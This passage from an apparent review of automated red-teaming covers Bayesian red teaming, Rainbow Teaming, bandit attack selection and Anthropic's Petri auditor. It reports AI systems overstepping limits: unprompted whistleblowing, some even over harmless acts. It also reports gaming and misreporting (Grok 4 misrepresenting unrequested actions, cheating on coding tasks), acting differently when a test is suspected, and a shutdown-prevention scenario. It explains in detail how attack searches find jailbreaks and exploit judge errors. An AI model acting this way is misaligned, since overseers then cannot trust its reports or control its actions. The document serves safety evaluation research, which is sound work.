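| Questions written by OPT-66B, a language model | 500,000 | 4.2 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 52.5 | 72.3 |
| ConvAI2 (small talk) | 116,000 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 16.4 | 4.8 | 45.0 |
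| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 13.9 | 7.2 | 40.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue (attempts to provoke chatbots) | 63,000 | 25.2 | 57.2 | 52.6 | 57.5 | 66.4 |

On the largest pool, the version with edits found about 8,200 failures, more than three times as many as the better of the two writing methods and about fifty times as many as random choice. The writing methods also needed a million extra queries, one for each input in the pool.

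Without edits, the gains were often small. The Gaussian process did no better than the simple ranking on ConvAI2 and 0.3 points better on the adversarial pool. Much of its success also came from the offensiveness number. Without that number, the Gaussian process found failures in 11.4% of queries on the OPT-66B pool, compared with 41.5% for the simple ranking.

Lee and colleagues used a published set of 100,000 prompts with stored GPT-3 continuations, so they never queried GPT-3 directly. Testing the most toxic prompts first produced toxic continuations 24.0% of the time, compared with 34.1% for random choice and 59.1% for the Gaussian process, which had the same toxicity scores. A statistical model fitted to the results can correct a fixed ranking's assumption about which inputs are dangerous when that assumption is wrong.

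The method also worked on Stable Diffusion, where a filter for sexual images served as the classifier. With 5,000 queries, the version with edits reached a failure rate of 71.3%, against 47.9% for the better writing method and 5.5% for random choice. Editing did not help against Marv, a deliberately sarcastic chatbot based on GPT-3.5, where the simple ranking reached 85.4% and the version with edits 82.8%.

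### The pool sets a ceiling

The gains on some pools were probably small because the simple ranking had already found most of the failing inputs. Random choice found failures in 1.1% of queries on ConvAI2, which implies that the pool contains about 1,300 failing inputs. The simple ranking and the Gaussian process each found about 960 of them. Even a perfect selection rule could not have exceeded a failure rate of about 6.4% with 20,000 queries, because it would have run out of failing inputs. The million questions written by Bloom contain roughly 8,000 failing inputs, and the Gaussian process found fewer than a third of them without edits, so there was much more room for a good selection rule to improve the results.

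Editing lets the search find failures outside the pool, but every edited input stays within three words of one in the pool. If the pool has no questions about medicine, the search will hardly ever test one. The chatbot experiments also used single messages, so they could not find failures that develop over a long conversation.

### The search inherits the classifier's errors

The Gaussian process learns to predict the classifier's scores, so it also learns to find inputs that the classifier scores wrongly. In the chatbot experiments, the classifier scored the input and the reply together, so an offensive question could raise the score of a harmless answer. When Lee and colleagues removed offensive inputs from the pool, the failure rate of the version with edits fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on the Bloom questions and from 45.0% to 21.2% on ConvAI2. On both pools, the reduced rate was still more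 than twice that of the best baseline.

Lee and colleagues also had people judge 500 randomly chosen test cases from each of three methods on ConvAI2. For the Bayesian version with edits, people confirmed 131 of the 224 cases the classifier had flagged, or 58%. For the two writing methods, the figures were 38% and 28%. They take this as a sign that their method does not severely exploit the classifier's errors.

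That comparison favors the Bayesian method, because the share of confirmed failures rises when a sample contains more real failures. The error rate on test cases that people found acceptable is more informative. The classifier wrongly flagged 93 of 314 of these for the Bayesian method (30%), but only 34 of 452 (8%) and 64 of 452 (14%) for the other two methods. The texts differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if the search had learned some of the classifier's mistakes. The Bayesian method still found more real failures, with people counting 186 in its sample and 48 in each of the others.

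Newer judges have similar problems. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 adversarial-attack responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced sample of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. They would do better on ordinary responses, because the first judge had already filtered out most of the obvious refusals here. But a search that keeps whatever its judge flags ends up with the same kind of sample. In one comparison, an attack that draws many responses and keeps the one its judge rates most harmful had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterward.

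### Different words, same failure

Bayesian red teaming found varied failures, as measured by Self-BLEU, where lower scores mean less word overlap. On the Bloom questions, the version with edits scored 46.2, compared with 51.6 for random choice and 58.9 for the writing method that found the most failures. But Lee and colleagues had set this version's limit just below the best baseline score, so the search was set up to beat the baselines on this measure. Replacing words also directly reduces word overlap, whether or not it leads to a new kind of failure.

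Self-BLEU, as used here, compares single words and pairs of words in the inputs and ignores the replies. It can therefore rate two questions as different when they provoke the same insult about the same group, or as similar when they differ only in naming a nurse or a soldier but may expose different prejudices. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes a test of such measures in which people wrote sets of texts with varied wording and either varied or similar content. Measures based on word sequences gave both kinds nearly the maximum score. According to *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), these measures work well on high-quality text, but their accuracy can fall below 40% on low-quality text. An automatic search may produce a lot of low-quality text.

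Google DeepMind's *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) encourages variety without counting words. It first restricts the choice to inputs that the Gaussian process predicts are likely to fail, then tests the one with the most uncertain prediction. With a threshold of 0 and a required failure probability of 50%, both A and B from the earlier example would qualify, and the rule would choose B. Testing a cluster of failures thoroughly lowers the uncertainty there, so the search moves elsewhere.

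Huang and colleagues applied this rule to existing questions, looking for wrong answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 100 queries, it found failures in 48% of yes-or-no reasoning questions and 30% of school maths questions, compared with 17.3% and 7.0% for random choice. The failures were still less varied than those found at random, scoring about 0.7 for the variety of their embeddings, compared with 1.0. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that varied embeddings also do not guarantee varied styles of attack or categories of harm. Rainbow Teaming and related methods instead define the categories in advance and keep separate results for each.

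### A count of failures is not a failure rate

The 41.2% in the table measures how well the search works and is a poor guide to how often BlenderBot-3B misbehaves. Random choice from the same pool found failures in 0.8% of queries. Reweighting the results, as active testing does, would not recover the pool's failure rate, because reweighting requires every input to have a known chance of selection, and this search takes the highest-scoring candidates.

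The search begins with 50 random inputs, which are a fair sample of the pool but too few to be much use for this purpose. At a failure rate of 0.8%, there is a 67% chance that none of them produces a failure. The search can still start because its scores, like AdaTest's, are graded.

Huang and colleagues treat estimating the average score as a separate task. They also use a Gaussian process for this, but choose the input that will most reduce uncertainty about the average. Any such average describes only the pool of inputs it comes from. Even the 0.8% applies to questions that a language model wrote, which may have little in common with what people ask a chatbot.

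## Rainbow Teaming and other ways to keep a search diverse

A search rewarded only for making the target model fail tends to find one attack that works and then return variants of it, as happened when Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning. A small change to a successful attack will probably work too, while a new kind of attack will probably fail and earn nothing. Training methods designed for variety can collapse in the same way. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) examined one based on GFlowNets, which train a language model to produce attacks in proportion to their reward instead of pursuing only the highest reward. The three attacks printed as examples of that method's output are all requests to find out where somebody lives.

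Researchers have tried to prevent this collapse by keeping a separate record for each kind of attack, learning which attack ingredients are worth combining, and retraining the target so that attacks that used to work no longer earn a reward.

### An archive with a place for each kind of attack

MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015, looks for many good solutions instead of a single best one. It sorts solutions into a grid, called the archive, with one axis for each feature the designer cares about. In each round, the algorithm picks a stored solution at random, changes it slightly and works out which cell the result belongs in. If that cell is empty, or the new solution is better than the one already there, the algorithm stores the new solution there. Each solution therefore competes only with others that have similar features.

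*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to attacks on language models. Its main grid has ten categories of risk, such as violence or self-harm, and ten styles of attack, such as role play or slang. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. One language model rewrites prompts, and another acts as the judge.

A smaller grid shows how a round works. The numbers are illustrative safety classifier scores for the responses to the stored prompts, where 1 means certainly unsafe.

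| | Role play | Slang | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Privacy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Hate | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

1. The program picks a parent prompt, with an equal chance for every cell. Suppose it picks the one for fraud and role play.
2. It picks a different cell as the destination, favouring cells with low scores. If the chance is proportional to one minus the score, it picks privacy and slang about 20% of the time, and privacy and role play about 5%. Suppose it picks privacy and slang.
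3. The rewriting model changes the parent once for each axis, first from fraud to privacy and then from role play to slang.
4. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. The target responds to the new prompt. The judge compares this response with the one that the cell's current prompt drew, voting several times and swapping the order of the two.
6. The prompt that drew the more harmful response keeps the cell.

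Suppose the new prompt scores 0.3. It replaces one that scored 0.1 and can later serve as a parent for other cells. A search that kept only its best attacks would discard it, because it already has one that scores 0.9. Samvelyan and colleagues found more successful attacks by reusing prompts across cells than by writing every prompt from scratch or changing prompts only within their own cells. In a separate test with trivia questions that the target gets wrong, the full method filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch.

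The judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one because attacks that both reach the maximum score can't be ranked by score. Samvelyan and colleagues also cite evidence that language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare answers than when they grade each one separately.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the finished archives drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, according to GPT-4. The figure was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the 100 prompts that the search kept, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary attempt succeeds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that the method has also helped developers evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

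A full archive doesn't necessarily contain 100 different failures, because the categories overlap and one effective prompt can fill many cells with slight changes. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter in step 4, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Choosing the destination in advance stops the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories, but the program never checks that a prompt matches its cell's style. It partly checks the risk category, because one of the two classifiers that measured success counted an attack as successful only if the response violated its cell's category.

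### Larger archives and trained attackers

Rainbow Teaming discards every prompt that loses the comparison for its cell, even if that prompt also causes a failure. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. Its judge scores each response separately, so the program can evaluate a batch of candidates at once. Scores reaching the maximum are also less of a problem, because a cell no longer needs a single winner. Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

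The hundredfold difference comes largely from the storage rule, since Rainbow Teaming can return at most 100 prompts from a grid of this size. Dang and colleagues report similar variety for the two methods, but they measured it on a version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the best prompt in each cell. Their result doesn't show how much the other 10,000 or so prompts repeat each other. The version with one prompt per cell is a fairer comparison with Rainbow Teaming, and it had a higher success rate, for example 95.6% against 54.4% on one set of starting prompts for Ministral.

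*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses the grid to train language models that write attacks. The grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. In each training step, the program names a cell and asks an attacker model for a prompt that belongs there. The reward for a response is a product:

reward = P(unsafe response) × P(requested risk category) × P(requested style)

Classifiers estimate all three probabilities. A prompt that is certain to draw an unsafe response, but has only a 10% chance of being in the requested category, scores at most 0.1. The attacker therefore gains little by repeating its most frequent attack when a different kind is requested. The styles are split among four attackers, and every 400 steps the program reassigns them according to which styles each attacker produces most.

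On three target models, the trained attackers covered 96% to 98% of the grid, while Rainbow Teaming covered 40% to 66%. But Rainbow Teaming started from weaker prompts than the trained attackers, which learned from a dataset that another attack method had already improved. A cell counts as covered if any prompt falls in it, even if the attack fails. On Gemma-2-9B, the trained attackers covered 98% of the grid, but their average score across it was only about 0.61.

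Attackers could also overfit to the particular model that classifies styles. To check for this, the researchers had a different model relabel the styles. The total score across the grid fell by 2% to 10%, but the method still scored higher than the two other training methods in that comparison.

A grid doesn't help if the scores don't separate stronger attacks from weaker ones. In a small experiment in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026), the search filled only 36 of 216 cells. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, no attack scored above 0.4, the value for an ambiguous response, so the search had no better attacks to build on. This may be partly due to the judge, which only looked for refusal phrases, had just a few possible scores, and, by Mitra's estimate, misjudged about 12% of responses.

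### Groups that form during the search

A program can also group attacks by similarity, without anyone naming the categories first. Shelar and Desell (2026) tested this in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. Their program chooses parents from the groups and stops using a group that has not improved for seven generations. They compared two rules for forming groups. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a group if it is close enough to the group's highest-scoring member. Under the density rule, it can join through any well-connected member, so groups can grow in chains.

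They combined each rule with two measures of similarity: the distance between embeddings, and a language model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. They ran each of the four combinations ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run, and started every run from the same 50 prompts.

Combining implication with the density rule preserved variety very poorly. In a typical run, one group contained 99.5% of all the grouped prompts. This can happen because the rule links prompts in chains. If prompt A is close to B, and B is close to C, the rule can put A and C together even when they have nothing in common. In an earlier test on 3,139 stored prompts, this combination put 80.6% of the grouped prompts in a group on a different topic, compared with 1.7% when the density rule used embeddings.

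The scores did not reflect this collapse. The density rule reached a median score of 0.80 for the best 50 prompts with either measure of similarity, while the leader rule reached 0.69 with embeddings and 0.63 with implication. A search without groups reached 0.60. Shelar and Desell do not conclude that the density rule is better than the leader rule, because results varied so much between runs that the intervals for the differences include zero. In every combination, the best prompts became more alike as the search went on, and keeping more groups did not reliably prevent this.

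### Learning which ingredients to try

The methods above follow a rule to spread the search, whereas a bandit algorithm uses earlier results to choose where to search next. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must pay for each try while finding out which machine pays best.

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, treat ten attack generators as the machines. They trained each generator to write in one of Rainbow Teaming's ten styles. One of their selection rules, called the upper confidence bound, picks the generator with the highest value of

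success rate so far + √2 × √(ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of attempts and *n* is the number made with that generator. Suppose that after 100 attempts one generator has succeeded in 30 of 50 tries and another in one of five. The first gets 0.60 + 0.43 = 1.03, and the second gets 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56. The rule picks the second because five tries are too few to rule it out. The other rule, called epsilon-greedy, picks the most successful generator 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

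Ziakas and colleagues compared epsilon-greedy with random choice against Llama 3.1 8B, with one attempt per request. When an untrained model wrote in all ten styles, the success rate was 38.5% with random choice and 50.9% with epsilon-greedy. With the trained generators, the rates were 55.8% and 58.7%. The test set had 104 requests, so the second gain is only three more successes, which could easily be chance. Training the generators raised the success rate more than using epsilon-greedy to choose among them.

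The bandit also made the attacks less varied. On a measure of how evenly the attempts were spread over the styles, where 1 is perfectly even, random choice scored 0.98 and the bandit with the trained generators scored 0.67. In a further experiment with ten attempts per request, epsilon-greedy put 75.7% of its attempts against Llama 3.1 8B into one style, while the upper confidence bound gave no style more than 17.2%.

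Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the bandit's choices can reveal which styles a model is most vulnerable to. Their results call for caution, though, because the two rules favoured the same style for only one of the four models tested. For GPT-4o, the upper confidence bound chose historical scenarios most often, while epsilon-greedy chose slang. A rule that settles on whatever works first can easily end up favouring a style that is good but not the best.

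### Choosing among millions of combinations

Ten generators are few enough to try in turn, but in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) choose from about 670 million pairs. Each pair combines a harmful request with a tactic for disguising it, drawn from a public collection of about 50,500 requests and 13,300 tactics. An earlier system, WildTeaming, drew combinations at random and had a language model write an attack from each. Zymet and colleagues keep this set-up, but their system learns which combinations to draw.

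Trying every pair is impossible, so the bandit has to generalise from the pairs it has tried to similar ones. A small neural network takes the embeddings of a request and a tactic, and predicts how likely the pair is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. In each trial, the program picks 500 pairs at random and, for each one, draws a number from a normal distribution with the predicted mean and spread. It tries the pair with the highest number, then updates the network with the judge's label. If the pair succeeded, the program excludes it from later trials.

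This rule, Thompson sampling, favours uncertain candidates for the same reason expected improvement does, but its choice is partly random. Suppose one pair has a predicted score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second gets the higher number about 26% of the time.

Zymet and colleagues tested an exploring version, with more uncertainty in its predictions, and an exploiting version, with less. Each method had 10,000 trials per target. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and how many different requests the successful attacks used.

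| Target | Successes: random | Successes: exploring | Successes: exploiting | Requests: random | Requests: exploring | Requests: exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 | 3,626 | 5,673 | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 | 2,465 | 5,579 | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

Both versions had more successes than random combination and spread them over more requests, but the exploiting version had more successes and the exploring version covered more requests. On Llama-3-70B, the exploiting version had five times as many successes as random combination, but they covered only 22% more requests. The exploring version had about a third as many successes as the exploiting version, but they covered 26% more requests. Its successful requests were also about as different from each other as those found by random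 combination, while the exploiting version's were more alike.

The same classifier supplied the reward and counted the successes, so part of the measured gain may come from the classifier's mistakes, as in Bayesian red teaming. Zymet and colleagues also tested the method on a public benchmark with a different classifier, where it did better than the other methods they list.

### Retraining the target

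Retraining the target on the failures found so far changes which prompts succeed against it. Samvelyan and colleagues did one round of this, training Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse the prompts from 12 archives and testing it on 300 prompts from three others. The success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they reran the whole search on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. Testing on the old prompts, even ones left out of training, had greatly overstated how safe the model had become.

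In Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to write prompts. The reward is a classifier's estimate of how likely the target's response is to be harmful. At regular intervals, the program trains the target to refuse all the successful prompts collected so far. It then resets the attacker and clears its record of past attempts so that it doesn't keep returning to attacks that used to work. If retraining the target lowers the reward for one kind of attack from 0.9 to 0.05, a kind with a reward of 0.4 becomes the best one available. The search therefore finds the easiest failures first and harder ones later.

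To measure coverage, Yun and colleagues sort the prompts into the safety classifier's categories of harm. Two prompts have a distance of 0 if they are in the same category and 1 if they are not, and the "categorical distance" is the average over all pairs. It is about 0.18 if 90% of the prompts fall in one category and 10% in another, and about 0.9 if the prompts are spread evenly over ten categories. On this measure, Active Attacks found more varied prompts than earlier methods, and the variety increased each round until it levelled off after five rounds. Prompts from the GFlowNet method and another method with a novelty bonus had looked fairly varied when measured by the distance between embeddings, but they came from few categories.

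For the paper's headline result, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a target on prompts from Active Attacks and another on prompts from the GFlowNet method, then attacked each copy with the other method. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the GFlowNet method 0.07%. They describe this as a more than 400-fold improvement, but the smaller rate is so close to zero that two or three more successes in a few thousand attempts could halve the ratio. The two rates are more informative. The copy trained on prompts from Active Attacks resisted nearly every attack from the GFlowNet method, while the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts still failed against almost a third of the attacks from Active Attacks.

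The retraining added only 6% to the running time, but it requires permission and access to train the target, which outside testers usually lack. The later rounds also attack a modified model, and retraining can introduce new faults, as the AdaTest repairs did. A tester who wants to know about the original model therefore has to rerun the later prompts on it.

### What counts as a different failure

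The number of cells filled depends on how the designer divides the grid. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, the category "non-violent crimes" includes fraud, theft, labour trafficking and hacking, so a single prompt about fraud can fill a cell meant to cover all of them. Splitting the category would lower the coverage even if the attacks stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that using other categories could change their scores, and they leave measuring the effect to future work.

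Transfer, meaning whether an attack also works on other models, shows how general a weakness is. It is sometimes taken as a sign of a good collection, but it does not measure variety, because a hundred copies of one attack that works everywhere would transfer perfectly. In the experiments by Samvelyan and colleagues, success rates fell by about half on average when they tried the prompts on a different model, though the change depended heavily on the direction. Prompts found on Llama 3 worked on Mistral 82% of the time, while those found on Mistral worked on Llama 3 only 10% of the time. Zymet and colleagues tested the transfer of a selection rule instead of finished prompts. An exploiting bandit trained on Mistral succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama-3-70B, compared with 8.8% for random combination and 45.0% for a bandit trained on Llama itself.

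A more serious objection to grids is that they find only the kinds of failure their designers thought of. A grid that sorts single messages by known harms and styles has no cell for a harm that nobody listed or for a failure that develops over a long conversation.

Searches without a grid also have this limit. Shelar and Desell's groups all descend from the 50 starting prompts, and the program scores them for only one category of harm. Zymet and colleagues choose among requests and tactics that people had already collected. Active Attacks has no list of attack styles, but the attacker gets no reward for a harm that the classifier does not detect. With a grid, at least, anyone can read the row and column labels and look for what is missing. Adding a category can also take fairly little work. To add a style to Red-Bandit, a developer trains one more generator and leaves the existing ten unchanged.

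## Petri: auditor agents that change course during a test

Most of the searches described so far send the target single messages, so they miss failures that develop over a long conversation. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests the target over whole conversations. A language model called the auditor plays the user, simulates the target's environment and decides after each reply what to do next.

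### From a seed to a score

A test begins with a seed instruction, a researcher's short description of a situation to create or a behaviour to look for. The auditor turns this into a scenario by writing the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and creating simulated tools for the target to use, such as a mailbox or a file search. When the target calls a tool, the auditor writes the result. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. At the end, a judge model scores the transcript. In the current version, which Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents, a conversation lasts at most 30 turns by default. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of 38 built-in dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and cites the messages that justify each score.

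One of Anthropic's published investigations tested whether models would expose wrongdoing by their organisation without being told to. The target worked as an autonomous agent in a fictional organisation and had a routine task, such as summarising documents for the next day's meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing lay deep in a large set of notes and emails. The target could ignore it or use its simulated tools to report it. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average whistleblowing score, about 0.8, and GPT-5 had the lowest, about 0.25.

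Anthropic then changed one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the target's explicit freedom to act on its own had the largest effect for most models, and GPT-5's score fell below 0.05. Scores fell less when the organisation's leaders were not complicit or when the "wrongdoing" was harmless. Models still sometimes tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that they may be following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm. A single transcript could not have supported that conclusion, because it would not have shown which part of the scenario the model was reacting to.

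### Adapting within a conversation and between rounds

Within a conversation, Petri's auditor adapts mainly by choosing the next message and by rolling back to an earlier point. One of the built-in seeds tests for sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. The auditor invents this user, steers the conversation, and rolls back when the target resists. This removes the failed attempt from the target's view, but the auditor can still use what it learned. A human red-teamer who starts a new chat after a refusal does much the same, but loses the earlier part of the conversation.

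Petri's auditor agent chooses what to try next by its own judgement instead of using a surrogate model and an acquisition function, so its selection rule cannot be written as a formula. Petri also runs its seeds in parallel, so a weakness the auditor finds under one seed does not influence the tests run from other seeds.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes an experiment that raised the auditor's budget from 30 turns to 235 against two Claude models. With the larger budget, the auditor produced a median of eight or nine branches per audit. The worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than a single, more realistic conversation that used about as much computing power. Some of that difference comes from selection, because the worst of nine attempts will usually be worse than a single attempt.

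People revise the seed instructions between rounds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the researchers spend most of their time listing possible behaviours and scenarios. They then draft seeds and try them on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily and so help to show whether a seed can bring out the behaviour. Finally, they read the transcripts and revise any seed that the auditor did not carry out as intended, for example by adding background if the auditor filled a gap with implausible details. As in AdaTest, people steer the search, but here they rewrite the instructions instead of accepting or rejecting individual tests.

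### What the first scores compared

In the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. The technical report lists deception, subversion of oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with human misuse among the behaviours that Petri brought out. On the overall score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than GPT-5, both at about 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o scored between 0.42 and 0.44. Scores for deceiving the user were much lower, at most about 0.07. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional", because 111 scenarios leave many unusual situations untested and the auditor's abilities limit what it can find.

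The average score depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly provoke the behaviour, a number that Anthropic describes as largely arbitrary, so a score of 0.15 does not mean that a model misbehaves 15% of the time. If a researcher added fifty seeds designed to provoke lying, every model's deception score would probably rise, even though the models had not changed.

Comparisons between models make more sense, but they are weaker than on a static benchmark because the auditor reacts to each target's replies. Two targets can start from the same seed, and one may face gentle questions while the other faces five increasingly forceful attempts. Adaptive exams correct for the difficulty of each question, but Petri doesn't measure how difficult a conversation was.

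Anthropic averages results over many conversations and several auditor and judge models. For version 2.0, it ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall and did about equally well. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. In the transcripts, it took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

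These large numbers overstate the evidence somewhat, since three judges reading one transcript do not provide three independent tests. Seeds can overlap too. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare copies of GPT-4.1 trained on differently filtered data, with 100 seeds for each of 15 failure modes. All the copies faced the same 1,500 seeds, which helps, but scores within a failure mode tended to be similar. If the correlation within each failure mode were only 0.1 (an illustrative figure), 1,500 audits would carry as much information about the average as

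1,500 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 138

independent ones. The average scores lay between 2.82 and 3.04 on the ten-point scale, and after allowing for the clustering, the researchers claimed that their filter beat only one alternative, training on a random half of the data.

The choice of auditor can matter more than any of this. *ANCHOR* (2026) tested a specially trained auditor, working with real coding agents, against Petri. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the trained auditor reached a harm score of 82.1, while Petri reached 13.0.

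### When the target notices the test

An auditor has to invent whole companies, mailboxes and codebases, which can look artificial. A target that recognises a test may behave better than in real use, which would make it look safer than it is. Anthropic had this problem in Petri's first release with its own top-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often speculated that it was being tested.

*Petri 2.0* separates two sources of a target's suspicion that it is being tested. Some clues come from the simulated environment, such as inconsistent tool results or an obviously planted temptation, and a better auditor can avoid them. Others come from the task itself, because a seed may have to give the target unusual authority or access to secrets to bring out the behaviour it tests for.

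Anthropic tried to reduce the avoidable clues in two ways. A classifier checked each of the auditor's moves and sent back any that looked unrealistic for a rewrite, and researchers edited the seeds by hand. On Claude models, the median relative drop in test-awareness was 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the edited seeds and 47.3% with both. These figures count only cases in which the target stated its suspicion.

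The changes also lowered several models' scores for taking drastic action unprompted. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets missed the temptations, which now came later and among more mundane material. This, more than better behaviour, likely explains the lower scores.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism without relying on what the target says. A judge model sees an audit transcript next to a real one and picks which is the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong one, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. On coding tasks that tempt the target to cheat, standard Petri's win rate was 4.6%. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised this to 32.8%. The change did not significantly affect how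 often the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated.

The real materials alone helped little in a scenario where the target learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero with those materials, rose to 15.0% when the researchers rewrote the seed instead, and reached 19.3% with both changes. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations that involved harmful requests. Even a perfectly realistic audit of a dangerous situation might therefore look like a test to some models, because real situations of that kind also look like tests to them.

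A newer method has the target model criticise the auditor's draft messages and pick the most realistic one. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, this raised win rates on 149 seeds for all four targets, though the rates all stayed well below 50%.

| Target | Standard Petri | With the target's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
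| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

With more realistic tests, concerning behaviour rose in three of the four target models and fell in GPT-5.5. It should have risen in all four if models always behaved better when they suspected a test.

Evidence from OpenAI also suggests that eval-awareness can make a model's test results better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. An agent might, for instance, proceed despite a warning because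 it thinks the test measures persistence.

One recent model does seem to behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result also fits Hsu and Arnesen's better than it first appears to, because the added line hints at what the benchmark measures.

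Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, looked for signs of test-awareness inside the model as well as in its words. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts contained evidence that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reported how often this happened but hardly estimated how it changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap because awareness can make a model behave better or worse, so readers cannot tell whether the audit's scores are too good or too bad.

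### Petri under new ownership

Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds AI evaluations (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 8 May 2026). Anthropic wants the rest of the industry to see the results as neutral and credible, which was harder while it owned a test on which its own model had come first.

Petri's third version came out at the same time. It separates the auditor from the target, so users can change one without the other, and has an add-on called Dish for testing coding agents. Dish runs the target inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, with that software's actual system prompt and tools. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the auditor still designs the scenario and can roll back. The realism classifier from version 2.0 is now optional and off by default, so two teams that both report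 "Petri results" may have run tests of quite different realism.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also avoids invented surroundings. It starts each audit from a public transcript of a real, ordinary coding session, which the auditor then continues.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and it publishes the results in its system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has an automated behavioural audit and a separate section headed "External comparisons using Petri". Based on its automated audits, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date in July and reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1 in September. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the Mythos 5.2 card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and shows that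 it also includes an automated audit.

### Blind spots and lost evidence

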